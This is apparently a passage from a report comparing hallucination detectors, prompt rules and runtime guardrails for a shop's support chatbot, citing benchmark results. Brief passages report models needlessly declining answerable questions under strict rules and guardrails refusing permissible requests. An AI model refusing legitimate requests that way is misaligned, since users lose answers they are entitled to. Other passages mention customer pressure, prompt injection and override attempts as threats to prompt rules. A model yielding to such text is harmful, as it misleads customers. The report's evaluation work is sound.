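Even if the scores measure accuracy, they are hard to interpret because the index doesn't give the number of correct samples. It lists 693 samples in seven categories, all types of error, such as a wrong name or circumstance. If there were no correct samples, a detector that flagged everything would score 1.00. With equal numbers of correct and hallucinated samples, Google's 0.4961 would be no better than chance.

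The delays are probably in seconds, because a check that calls a language model can't finish in four milliseconds. Provenance LLM takes about six times as long as MiniCheck for a gain of 0.015. The index doesn't show that this small difference is real, and a shop with a live chat would have good reason to choose MiniCheck.

### Seven tools on questions about medicines

Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* uses PlaceboBench, a benchmark the company built from 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each question from official European Medicines Agency documents, giving 483 responses. People marked the unsupported passages and reviewed the marks. Between 24% and 65% of each model's responses contained a hallucination.

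Blue Guardrails then tested its own detector and six others. Its detector classified 94.4% of responses correctly. The others scored between 53.6% (Vectara's HHEM) and 62.3% (AWS's Bedrock Guardrails). RAGAS, an open-source tool running on GPT-5.2, scored 62.0%.

According to Blue Guardrails, a program that flagged every response would be right about 45% of the time. A program that flagged nothing would therefore be right about 55% of the time, more often than HHEM and only seven points below AWS.

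The choice of thresholds may explain part of these poor results. For HHEM, RAGAS and AWS, the company picked the threshold with the highest F1 on the test data, then compared the tools by accuracy. When 45% of responses are hallucinated, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 62%, so a weak detector can get its best F1 by flagging almost everything, which gives poor accuracy. A threshold chosen for accuracy would have raised these tools' accuracy to at least 55%, the score for flagging nothing, and perhaps well above it.

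Microsoft's detector couldn't handle source texts over 55,000 characters, so its score covers only 294 of the 483 responses. This complicates the comparison and also matters in practice, because a guardrail with this limit can't check answers based on longer documents.

Blue Guardrails also measured how well four tools located the hallucinated text. Its own tool had an F1 of 92.3%, while those from Microsoft, Google and Bespoke Labs reached 22% to 24%. In Belikova and Rykov's study, a typical human annotator had a character-level F1 of only 65% against the other annotators. The two tests used different data and scoring, but 92.3% is still surprisingly high. Blue Guardrails built both the benchmark and the top-scoring tool, so its tool may follow the annotators' definition of a hallucination more closely than the other tools do.

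The comparison is better evidence that general-purpose detectors can do badly on long medical documents than that one product is 94% accurate.

In an academic comparison of five kinds of detector on six retrieval-based applications, Sardana (2025) found that some consistently caught wrong answers with high precision and recall. This study is also linked to a vendor, since its code is in a repository run by Cleanlab, whose Trustworthy Language Model was one of the detectors tested.

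### Why scores fall on new data

Detectors can be much more accurate on artificial errors than on natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tested the same methods on both kinds. The artificial errors came from HaluEval, a dataset for which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. A small Mistral model trained on such answers caught 99.3% of them. When trained on natural errors from RAGTruth instead, it caught 70.0%, and its F1 score fell from 0.996 to 0.671.

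The artificial errors were easy to tell from correct answers by their wording, but the natural errors looked much like correct answers. Some tests have become too easy to be useful. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu* marks a medical hallucination test as saturated.

The same team at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University built a dataset called TRIVIA+ to test detectors on longer source texts. It contains natural answers from three language models, and up to six people labelled each sentence. A single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, so the task is hard even for people. When the source text grew from under 1,000 characters to over 5,000, the F1 score of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge fell from 0.71 to 0.62. The trained Mistral detector's score fell further, from 0.73 to 0.50.

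The decline was smaller on LLM-AggreFact, where Hobbs and Hinson report that one decision model's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% for documents under 200 words to 74.7% for those of 800 words or more. Longer documents in these datasets may also differ in subject, so length might not be the only cause.

A change of subject can harm detectors that read a model's internal signals even more. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained such detectors on one medical dataset and tested them on others. One scored 0.954 on new examples from its own dataset, 0.737 on a related set and 0.499 on questions from a medical exam. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that a detector trained on general questions didn't carry over to legal or financial ones. It concludes that operators need labelled examples from each new field.

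Replacing the chatbot's model can cause the same failure. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of detector on the internal signals of one model and applied them to two others of similar size, where their accuracy fell almost to chance. Operators have to retrain this kind of detector after every change of model, whereas a detector that reads only text keeps working, though possibly less well.

Newer models can also make errors that are harder to find. In the study by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy as a detector was 81.6% on summaries from older, specialised models and 65.9% on FaithBench, whose summaries come from more recent models. MiniCheck's fell from 79.9% to 55.7%. Part of this fall is because FaithBench uses articles chosen for their difficulty, and the study doesn't separate that from the effect of newer models.

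RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact and FaithBench are all in English, so their results may not hold in other languages. A shop that serves customers in Polish or Turkish should test a detector in those languages.

Text written to mislead a detector can also change its verdict, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found large differences between decision models in how often this works.

### Re-evaluations with better labels

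Some of the reported progress in hallucination detection came from poor labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that many studies use to label answers automatically. An answer that shares too few words with the reference counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

The researchers had two small models answer three sets of factual questions without source text. They labelled each answer with ROUGE and again with GPT-4o mini as a judge, then compared how well the same detectors did under each set of labels. For one model and question set, the AUC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with the ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the GPT-4o mini labels. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score.

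Semantic entropy's score fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same questions. With the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, its score changed little on average, so the damage from bad labels varied widely between the two models.

ROUGE penalises long answers, so a detector that mainly responds to length can look as if it detects hallucinations. Simple measures of answer length did as well as some sophisticated detectors, or better. Three people checked the labels on 200 answers, including many on which ROUGE and the judge, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. They found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE had labelled as hallucinated were, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini had labelled that way. GPT-4o mini's labels also count a refusal to answer as a hallucination, which is the opposite of what the shop would want.

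Human labels contain mistakes too. *Verifying the Verifiers* collected 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous statements, about 16% in total. After correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous statements, the team tested the detectors again:

| Detector | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
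| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |

MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, dropped from second place to fifth among the nine detectors ranked. o1 scored 88.7, the best result in the study, when its prompt included nine worked examples.

The corrections probably favour language models somewhat. Reviewers looked only at statements where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label and gave convincing reasons, so mistakes shared by the label and all four models stayed in the data. The team excluded those four models from the ranking, but other language models may share their mistakes. The 16% also isn't an estimate for whole benchmarks, because the team filtered and rebalanced the statements first.

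The corrections cast doubt on GauntletScore's best result, its lead of nearly nine points over nimble-v4-max on AggreFact-CNN. In the sample from that dataset, the number of statements labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. If the other labels are similarly unreliable, the lead may partly reflect agreement with wrong labels.

### Stronger judges, their delay and their price

By late 2026, general-purpose language models had caught up with the best specialised detectors, but neither group was as reliable as humans. Hobbs and Hinson gave one of the leading general-purpose models 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact, with a single instruction and no examples. The model scored 79.6% and GauntletScore scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference well within the margin of error.

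The models make different kinds of mistakes, as the results on this sample show:

| Detector | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 79.5% | 20.3% |
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% |

The general-purpose model caught about 12 more of every 100 unsupported claims than decision model A did, but it also rejected about 10 more of every 100 supported claims. Because most of a shop's answers are correct, the general-purpose model would add far more false alarms than catches unless the shop raised the model's threshold.

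Wrong or ambiguous labels probably account for some of the missing 20 points, but not all of them. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compared a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with human annotators on 109 claims from English biographies. The model agreed with the human labels on 75.7% of the claims, while two people agreed with each other on 88.1%. The sample is small, and the claims were about general facts, not a supplied document.

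The wording of the question given to a detector can affect its accuracy as much as the choice of model. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found that replacing a generic question with one about faithfulness raised Jev's AUC on RAGTruth from 0.79 to 0.88.

LLM judges and decision models differ much more clearly in cost and speed than in accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that LLM judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as decision models and took 28 to 350 times as long. The differences in accuracy were statistically significant in at most eight of 27 tests. The task was grading answers against written criteria, so the results may not apply exactly to detecting hallucinations. According to the guide, Jev takes about 10 milliseconds to score a response. Multiplying that time by 28 to 350 gives about 0.3 to 3.5 seconds for an LLM judge.

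Several small models can also replace one large judge. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a system that combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters each. On eight tests of faithfulness, RAIM's balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower than a leading model's, but it cost about one sixty-fourth as much.

A cascade can also save money by having a cheap model check every answer and pass only the uncertain cases to an expensive one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this with Jev as the cheap model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the cascade sent 34% of items to GPT-6 and kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy for 57% of its fee. Those tests covered several judging tasks, including hallucination detection. On HaluEval, whose artificial errors are relatively easy to detect, Jev alone was right 87.5% of the time.

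A cascade saves little when the cheap model is weak on the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a test in which Jev performed close to chance, and the system had to pass at least 92% of items to the second model to meet its accuracy target. For those items, the operator would pay for both models and wait for both.

Researchers disagree about whether the more expensive second model in a cascade would correct the cheaper first model's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades with fast, inexpensive LLM judges as the second model were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, because the models tended to be wrong in the same places. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), a decision model and a leading language model had similar accuracy on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact but made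 different errors. Hobbs and Hinson note, however, that the cascade in that study changed the cost more than the accuracy.

For refund questions, the shop could therefore send every answer to both models instead of only the uncertain ones, and withhold any answer that either model flags. This would catch some errors that the cheap model passes with high confidence, but it would also block more correct answers.

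## What can instructions in the prompt do about hallucinations?

An operator can add a prompt rule in a minute, without buying or running a detector. In published tests, such rules have removed between almost none and all of a model's hallucinations. They tend to work best when the model can tell that the answer is missing from its input, and worst when it has to judge its own memory. Small changes in wording greatly affect the results, and some of the strictest wordings also suppress many correct answers.

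### Kinds of prompt rule

| Rule | How it could help | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not hallucinate" | Makes cautious wording more likely | It doesn't tell the model which statements are false |
| "Say you do not know" | Makes abstention an acceptable reply | The model may not recognise that it doesn't know |
| "Answer only from these documents" | Directs the model to text it can check | The model may still add details from memory |
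| "Cite the passage" | Makes the model look for support | The passage may not support the claim, or may not exist |
| "Do not discuss product safety" | Removes a group of risky questions | It does nothing for the subjects that remain |
| "A wrong answer costs three points" | Gives a reason to abstain when unsure | The model may misjudge its chance of being right |

All six kinds of rule work the same way, by adding to the text from which the model calculates the probability of each next token. Suppose a customer asks when the kettle's manufacturer started, and the shop's documents don't give the date. Without a rule about admitting ignorance, the model might begin its reply with "The company started in" 95% of the time and "I don't have that information" 5% of the time (these numbers are invented). Adding the rule might change those figures to 40% and 60%. In the remaining 40% of cases, the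 model completes the sentence with a year, and nothing checks the finished reply against the rule.

To follow the instruction "say you do not know", the model must also recognise that it doesn't know. If it has learned a wrong date from its training data, it may give that date without any sign of doubt. "Answer only from these documents" is easier to follow, because the documents are part of the input and the model can look for the date there. A topic rule is easier still, since the model only has to recognise what the question is about. Aesthetify's instruction about the word "Facharzt" was close to a topic rule.

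Sometimes the model has the necessary information but doesn't use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to tell the user when it isn't. A prompt rule might help by making the model more likely to act on that information.

An instruction to cite sources works better if it requires the model to quote the passage before answering. If the passage contains "within 30 days", those words are already in the text when the model generates the number, which makes "30" more likely. If the model writes "60 days" before it looks for a passage, the passage can't change the number.

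### Apple's "Do not hallucinate"

In August 2024, a Reddit user found prompts for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, in a test version of macOS 15.1. Software developer Simon Willison (2024) published one of them in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*. It instructs a model to improve a draft email reply, asks for a concise, natural result of no more than 50 words, and ends with "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

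According to Heise's *AI*, a German news report, commentators questioned whether an instruction could stop a model from inventing facts. They had similar doubts about another of Apple's rules, which told the model to produce only valid JSON, a format for structured data. They thought it more important for software to check the output and ask the model again if it was invalid. That works well for JSON because a simple program can check the format, but no equally simple program can check whether the claims in an email are true.

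A reader commenting under MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* objected more specifically that the rule won't work because the AI doesn't know whether it is hallucinating. This is partly right, as shown by the errors that models repeat consistently. But probes and token probabilities can detect other errors, which suggests that models often have some information about their own reliability that a rule could get them to use.

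Besides this rule, Apple used a separate prompt that told the model to find the questions in an incoming email and suggest short answers to each. The recipient chose the answers, and the model worked them into the reply. If a friend asked what time dinner was, the recipient could pick "7 pm", so the model didn't have to invent a time. Apple described this step in the prompt as a way to reduce hallucination, and it probably helps more than the words "Do not hallucinate" because it supplies the missing fact.

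The published prompts show that Apple's engineers thought the rule was worth including, at least in a test version. But the prompts came without any comparison of replies written with and without the rule, so readers can't tell from them whether it worked.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Despite this instruction, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

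They explain such guesses in two stages. The first is pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. The team compares writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task. A model that can't tell a right birthday from a wrong one will therefore write wrong birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

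Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is always the better choice. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining. A developer who tunes a model to do well on these tests will teach it to guess.

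The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks are the main reason today's models hallucinate. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles with different scoring rules. With no penalty for errors, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of one point, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. Scoring can therefore teach a model to guess or to abstain, at least on puzzles.

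Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests. The instructions for each question would include a confidence target, t, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a target of t = 0.75, the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, which doesn't match its formula). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

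The team wants such targets in mainstream tests, including programming tests, so that developers have a reason to train for them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the work, published in *Nature*. One test, AA-Omniscience, already penalises wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the test's main index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

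An operator who rents a model can't change how its developer trained it but can put a confidence target or a penalty in the system prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) does this by describing rewards for answering and abstaining, along with principles of humility and truthfulness, without changing the model.

### Tests of simple rules

In a 2025 clinical study, Omar and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. They gave the cases to six language models, with and without a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations. The prompt reduced the share of cases in which the models elaborated on the invented detail from 66% to 44% on average. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. The task was harder than admitting ignorance, because the model had to challenge something the user had presented as fact.

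In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) got much larger reductions with a system prompt that told models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The test had 50 questions in five groups of ten. In one group, the supplied text contained the answer. The other four groups covered missing answers, two sources that contradicted each other, text on the right subject that lacked the answer, and users who demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question. Hintsanen counted an answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained.

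| Model | Hallucinations without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% |

The rule made the biggest difference when sources disagreed. GPT-4o mini picked one of the two answers in all ten cases without the rule, and abstained in all ten with it. The rule would help the shop if its search returned both the old returns page and the new one.

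Hintsanen also gave the models 100 general-knowledge questions with no source text. Without the rule, no model abstained on any question. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62. Any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one, so this tested only whether the models followed the rule.

These percentages are probably better than a live chatbot would achieve. The main test was small, and in most cases the model only had to detect that the text it was given lacked an answer or contained two. The models Omar and colleagues tested had no such text to check against, which may be why the prompt helped them less.

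*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers many more situations, combining 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and others leave out a necessary fact. In one example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog, based on a dose per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Asking for the weight or pointing out that it's missing counts as abstaining.

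Without a special prompt, the best of 20 models, Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the unanswerable questions on average. GPT-4o abstained on 69% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on 66%. Extra training in reasoning made two open models give more correct answers but abstain 24% less on average. Their written reasoning often included doubts missing from the final answer.

The team then tried a longer system prompt, which included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions rather than guess. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with no significant increase in needless abstention. The prompt also contained other instructions, including one about the date when the model's knowledge ended, so the result can't be attributed to the "I don't know" instruction alone. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend the approach as a practical aid but doubt that it fixes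 the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

Models vary enormously in how well they use permission to abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified 200 invented species of microbe. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species, but 33.6% of the replies still assigned the species to a group. The rate was 0.5% for OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, about 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 nano's first place on invented species doesn't show that it is the best model for questions about real microbes.

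### Penalties and confidence thresholds

If a model is told the penalty for a wrong answer, it should abstain more often as the penalty rises. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty, and got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

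With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, answering nearly everything can be sensible, because answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 100 points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than about 99% sure. At that penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right would average −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains would score zero.

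Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. This conclusion is too broad, since Hintsanen's rule had a large effect on questions with source text. But their work does suggest that a penalty in the prompt is a poor way to make a model cautious about questions it normally answers.

In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models with stated thresholds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that these models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

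Moon's own study, from November 2026, separates the effect of a threshold from that of other wording. It tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. The table shows the average share of questions the models declined to answer. Every row except the first and last includes a 75% threshold or an equivalent penalty.

| Wording of the prompt | Abstention |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4% |
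| Abstain if the chance of being correct is below 75% | 20% |
| The same rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |
| The rule expressed as penalty points | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The rule, plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |

When the prompt offered the reply "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without that line, raising the threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although it should have made the models more cautious. The threshold also had little effect on eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, once the prompt included the line.

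One possible reason is that the models couldn't estimate their chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows this probability. Moon therefore supplied the probability. A model told that its answer has a 70% chance of being correct should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means obeying it perfectly, so a poor estimate of their own knowledge was not the only problem for these small models.

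A rule that works on one model can also fail on another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes giving Google's Gemma 3 27B a threshold instruction written for GPT-4o. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. An operator who replaces a chatbot's model should test the prompt rules again.

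Less mathematical wording can also change the kind of errors a model makes. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) found that praising caution in the prompt reduced confident errors by the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while praising competence made its answers shorter but riskier. The study tested only this model.

### Correct answers lost to caution

In Moon's study, the "I abstain" line with a 75% threshold removed nearly all the false answers, but it also removed about 40 of every 47 correct ones. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they got about 47 of every 100 questions right and 53 wrong. With the line and the threshold, they answered only nine of every 100, getting between seven and eight right and one or two wrong.

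That trade might be acceptable for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but the shop's customers would soon stop using one that declined nine questions in ten. The models in this study were small and answered from memory, so a stronger model with the shop's policy in its input should lose far fewer correct answers. In Hintsanen's test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten questions that could be answered from the supplied text. That is 10%, but with only ten questions, the true rate could be 1% or 30%.

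Kirichenko and colleagues found little needless abstention on most of their datasets, even with the longer system prompt. Their definition of abstention includes answering with a caveat or asking for clarification, so it covers many useful replies. A rule that allows only an answer or "I abstain" excludes these replies.

Some models decline many questions even without a strict rule in the prompt. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about people, places and other entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave answers that matched the facts 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its replies and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 also declined about half of the questions. Some of these refusals were probably right, since the models may not have known the answers, but a stricter prompt rule could make such models decline even more.

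*KGHaluBench* recommends what it calls constructive abstention, in which the model declines to answer and explains where the user can find the answer. The shop could instruct the model to send customers to the manufacturer's website when the documents don't cover a question. The operator should supply the web address, or the model may invent one.

### Rules weakened by other text

Other instructions in a system prompt can work against the rule about hallucinations. Moon's request for a short reply cut abstention from 20% to 9%. Support chatbots often have an instruction to be brief, so the shop could weaken its own rule this way without noticing.

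The same request also undid training to abstain. Moon trained one model to abstain at high thresholds, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only about 1% of questions. After Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered more than 93%.

The order of instructions may also matter. Shuffling the rules affected the results of DynaGuard, which checks text against a list of rules. Chatbots do a different task, but they also process their rules as one long sequence of text.

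A rule can also lose its effect in a long conversation. By the twentieth message, it may be thousands of words back, with the chatbot's own confident replies in between. The tests described here used mostly single questions, so they don't measure how quickly this happens. The shop could have its software repeat the rule next to each new message, which costs little.

Customers can also weaken the rule's effect, because the model receives their messages in the same input. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but nothing enforces it. A customer who writes "Just give me a year, and don't say you're not sure" makes the model more likely to give a year instead of abstaining.

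When users demanded confident answers to ten unanswerable questions, GPT-4o mini gave unsupported answers to five without Hintsanen's rule and to none with it. Such a small test can't show how well the rule would work against someone who keeps trying, or against a prompt injection hidden in a document. Willison thought Apple's prompts looked "pretty susceptible" to prompt injection. An email assistant is especially exposed because strangers write part of its input.

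### The case for prompt rules

A 20-word rule adds perhaps 30 tokens to an input that may already contain several pages of policy. The model processes these tokens almost instantly, so the customer notices no delay, and the operator pays almost nothing extra. The chatbot can also keep streaming its answers.

A prompt rule also acts before the model makes a mistake. A guardrail that catches an invented date usually replaces the reply with a fixed message, while a model that follows a good rule can write a reply that fits the conversation. It might tell the customer that it can't find when the manufacturer started, then answer the customer's other question in the same message.

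Newer models often follow such rules better. In Hintsanen's test without source text, the same instruction made GPT-3.5 Turbo abstain on 62 questions and the later GPT-4o on all 100. But a more capable model isn't always better at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench*, the largest version of Llama 3.1 abstained correctly on 68% of unanswerable questions, and the smallest, with about one-fiftieth as many parameters, on 66%. The reasoning training that made models better at mathematics also made them worse at abstaining. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than almost all those in these tests, and they may follow prompt rules better or need them less.

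Because the effect depends so much on the model and the wording, the shop should test several versions of a rule on its own saved questions. About half should be questions whose answers are in its documents, so that it can also count needless refusals.

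## When is a prompt rule enough, and when does a guardrail add something?

Whether the shop should add a guardrail to its prompt rule depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether the guardrail has evidence to check the answer against. Few experiments compare the two methods on hallucinations, and companies that sell guardrails ran most of the related tests.

### Side-by-side comparison

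| | Prompt rule | Runtime guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The question, the conversation and the source text, but not the finished answer | The finished answer, plus any question, source text or outside evidence that the operator supplies |
| Enforcement | None; it only makes some answers more likely | Can block, replace or label an answer, if the operator has switched this on |
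| Delay | Almost none, and streaming continues | Under 0.2 s for some small classifiers, seven seconds or more for some LLM judges; blocking may rule out streaming |
| Cost | A few dozen extra tokens per question | An extra model run for most answers, plus hosting or fees |
| Records for audit | The rule's wording, but not whether the model followed it | A score, verdict and action for each answer, if the operator logs them |
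| Typical errors | The model ignores the rule, declines needlessly or trusts a false memory | Missed hallucinations, blocked correct answers, unchecked answers after a crash |
| Maintenance | Retest the wording after a change of model or prompt | Retest after a change of model, adjust the threshold, and keep the software and source text up to date |

Guardrail records can matter in a dispute. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy chatbot that logs every guardrail event so that staff can audit it. A log can also count against the operator, for example if it shows that the software sent a false answer that the guardrail had flagged.

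### A judge also runs on a prompt

The two methods overlap, because an LLM judge is a language model following a prompt. It can fail to follow an instruction such as "Flag any claim that the policy doesn't support", just as the chatbot can fail to follow its own instructions. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading models and five specialised guard models on safety policies written into the prompt, and found the models "far from reliable". *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding one harmless, irrelevant document to a safety guardrail's input made its verdicts significantly worse.

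Unlike a prompt rule such as "check your answer before you reply", the judge reads the finished answer in a separate call, and code acts on its verdict. Its task is narrower than the chatbot's, since it only has to decide whether "60 days" matches the policy. The operator can also give it evidence that the chatbot didn't have. If the verdict is "unsupported", the code withholds the reply, whatever the chatbot's model would have done.

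Giving a guardrail evidence to check against seems to matter more than making the check a separate model call. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tested medical chatbots by having Llama 3.1 70B play patients who forget details or ramble. The simulated patient had to stick to a medical record, but without a check it invented symptoms in 24.2% of responses. A verifier that relied on a prompt alone cut this to 17.8%. A verifier that also retrieved related medical terms, and compared each claim with them and the patient's record, cut it to 6.7%. The same Llama model wrote and checked the responses, so the improvement didn't require a different model.

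*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar gap on difficult questions about scientists. Detectors that used only the model's internal signals or its uncertainty had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.66, while one given the scientists' full profiles reached 0.987. The comparison is uneven because the profiles contained the answers, but a guardrail given a shop's returns policy is in much the same position as the detector with the profiles.

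### Are prompts insufficient?

Whether a chatbot needs a guardrail depends on how often the model breaks the prompt rule, and on whether the guardrail results in fewer mistakes than the rule. Guardrail companies often argue that prompts are insufficient because a model can fail to follow them. This does happen, but not necessarily often enough for every chatbot to need a guardrail.

The most informative test comes from AWS, which sells guardrails. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that can take actions such as transferring money. Half of the requests would lead to a forbidden action, such as a transfer above a limit, and the rest were permissible. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5. In the guardrail tests, it wasn't given the policy, and a separate model checked each action before the software carried it out.

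| Set-up | Forbidden requests that succeeded | Permissible requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No policy and no guardrail | 98.5% | 0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guardrail trained for this task | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guardrail | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-6-luna as guardrail | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised guardrail | 32.5% | 2.8% |

Putting the policy in the prompt prevented about 85% of the violations. The trained guardrail did better, but only after ten rounds of training on examples of the same kinds of policy. Only two of the eight guardrail set-ups without this training let through fewer violations than the prompt did. An operator who replaced a good prompt with an average guardrail could therefore see more violations. Shang and colleagues didn't test the prompt and a guardrail together, though most operators would want to use both.

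NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a test of adding guardrails to a prompted chatbot, using 215 conversations. With only a system instruction and a knowledge base, the chatbot handled 75% of policy violations correctly. Adding three kinds of guardrail raised this to 98.9% and increased the average delay from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. Filters for harmful content in questions and answers accounted for eight percentage points of the gain. Checks of the user's message for forbidden topics and attempts to override the instructions accounted for the other 16. The post doesn't report how many acceptable requests the guardrails refused.

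*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Vectara, another seller, tested agents that use tools such as calendars and order databases. It compared extra safety instructions with a guardrail on six models. The instructions changed the models' scores by between −0.3 and +5.5 points, while the guardrail raised them by 2.8 to 7.7. The weakest models tended to gain most from instructions, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 0.4 points. The guardrail fixed 30 of that model's 151 failures and turned two of its 429 successes into failures. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, ran the guardrail and graded the results, which may have favoured the guardrail. The agents with a guardrail also got up to two extra attempts.

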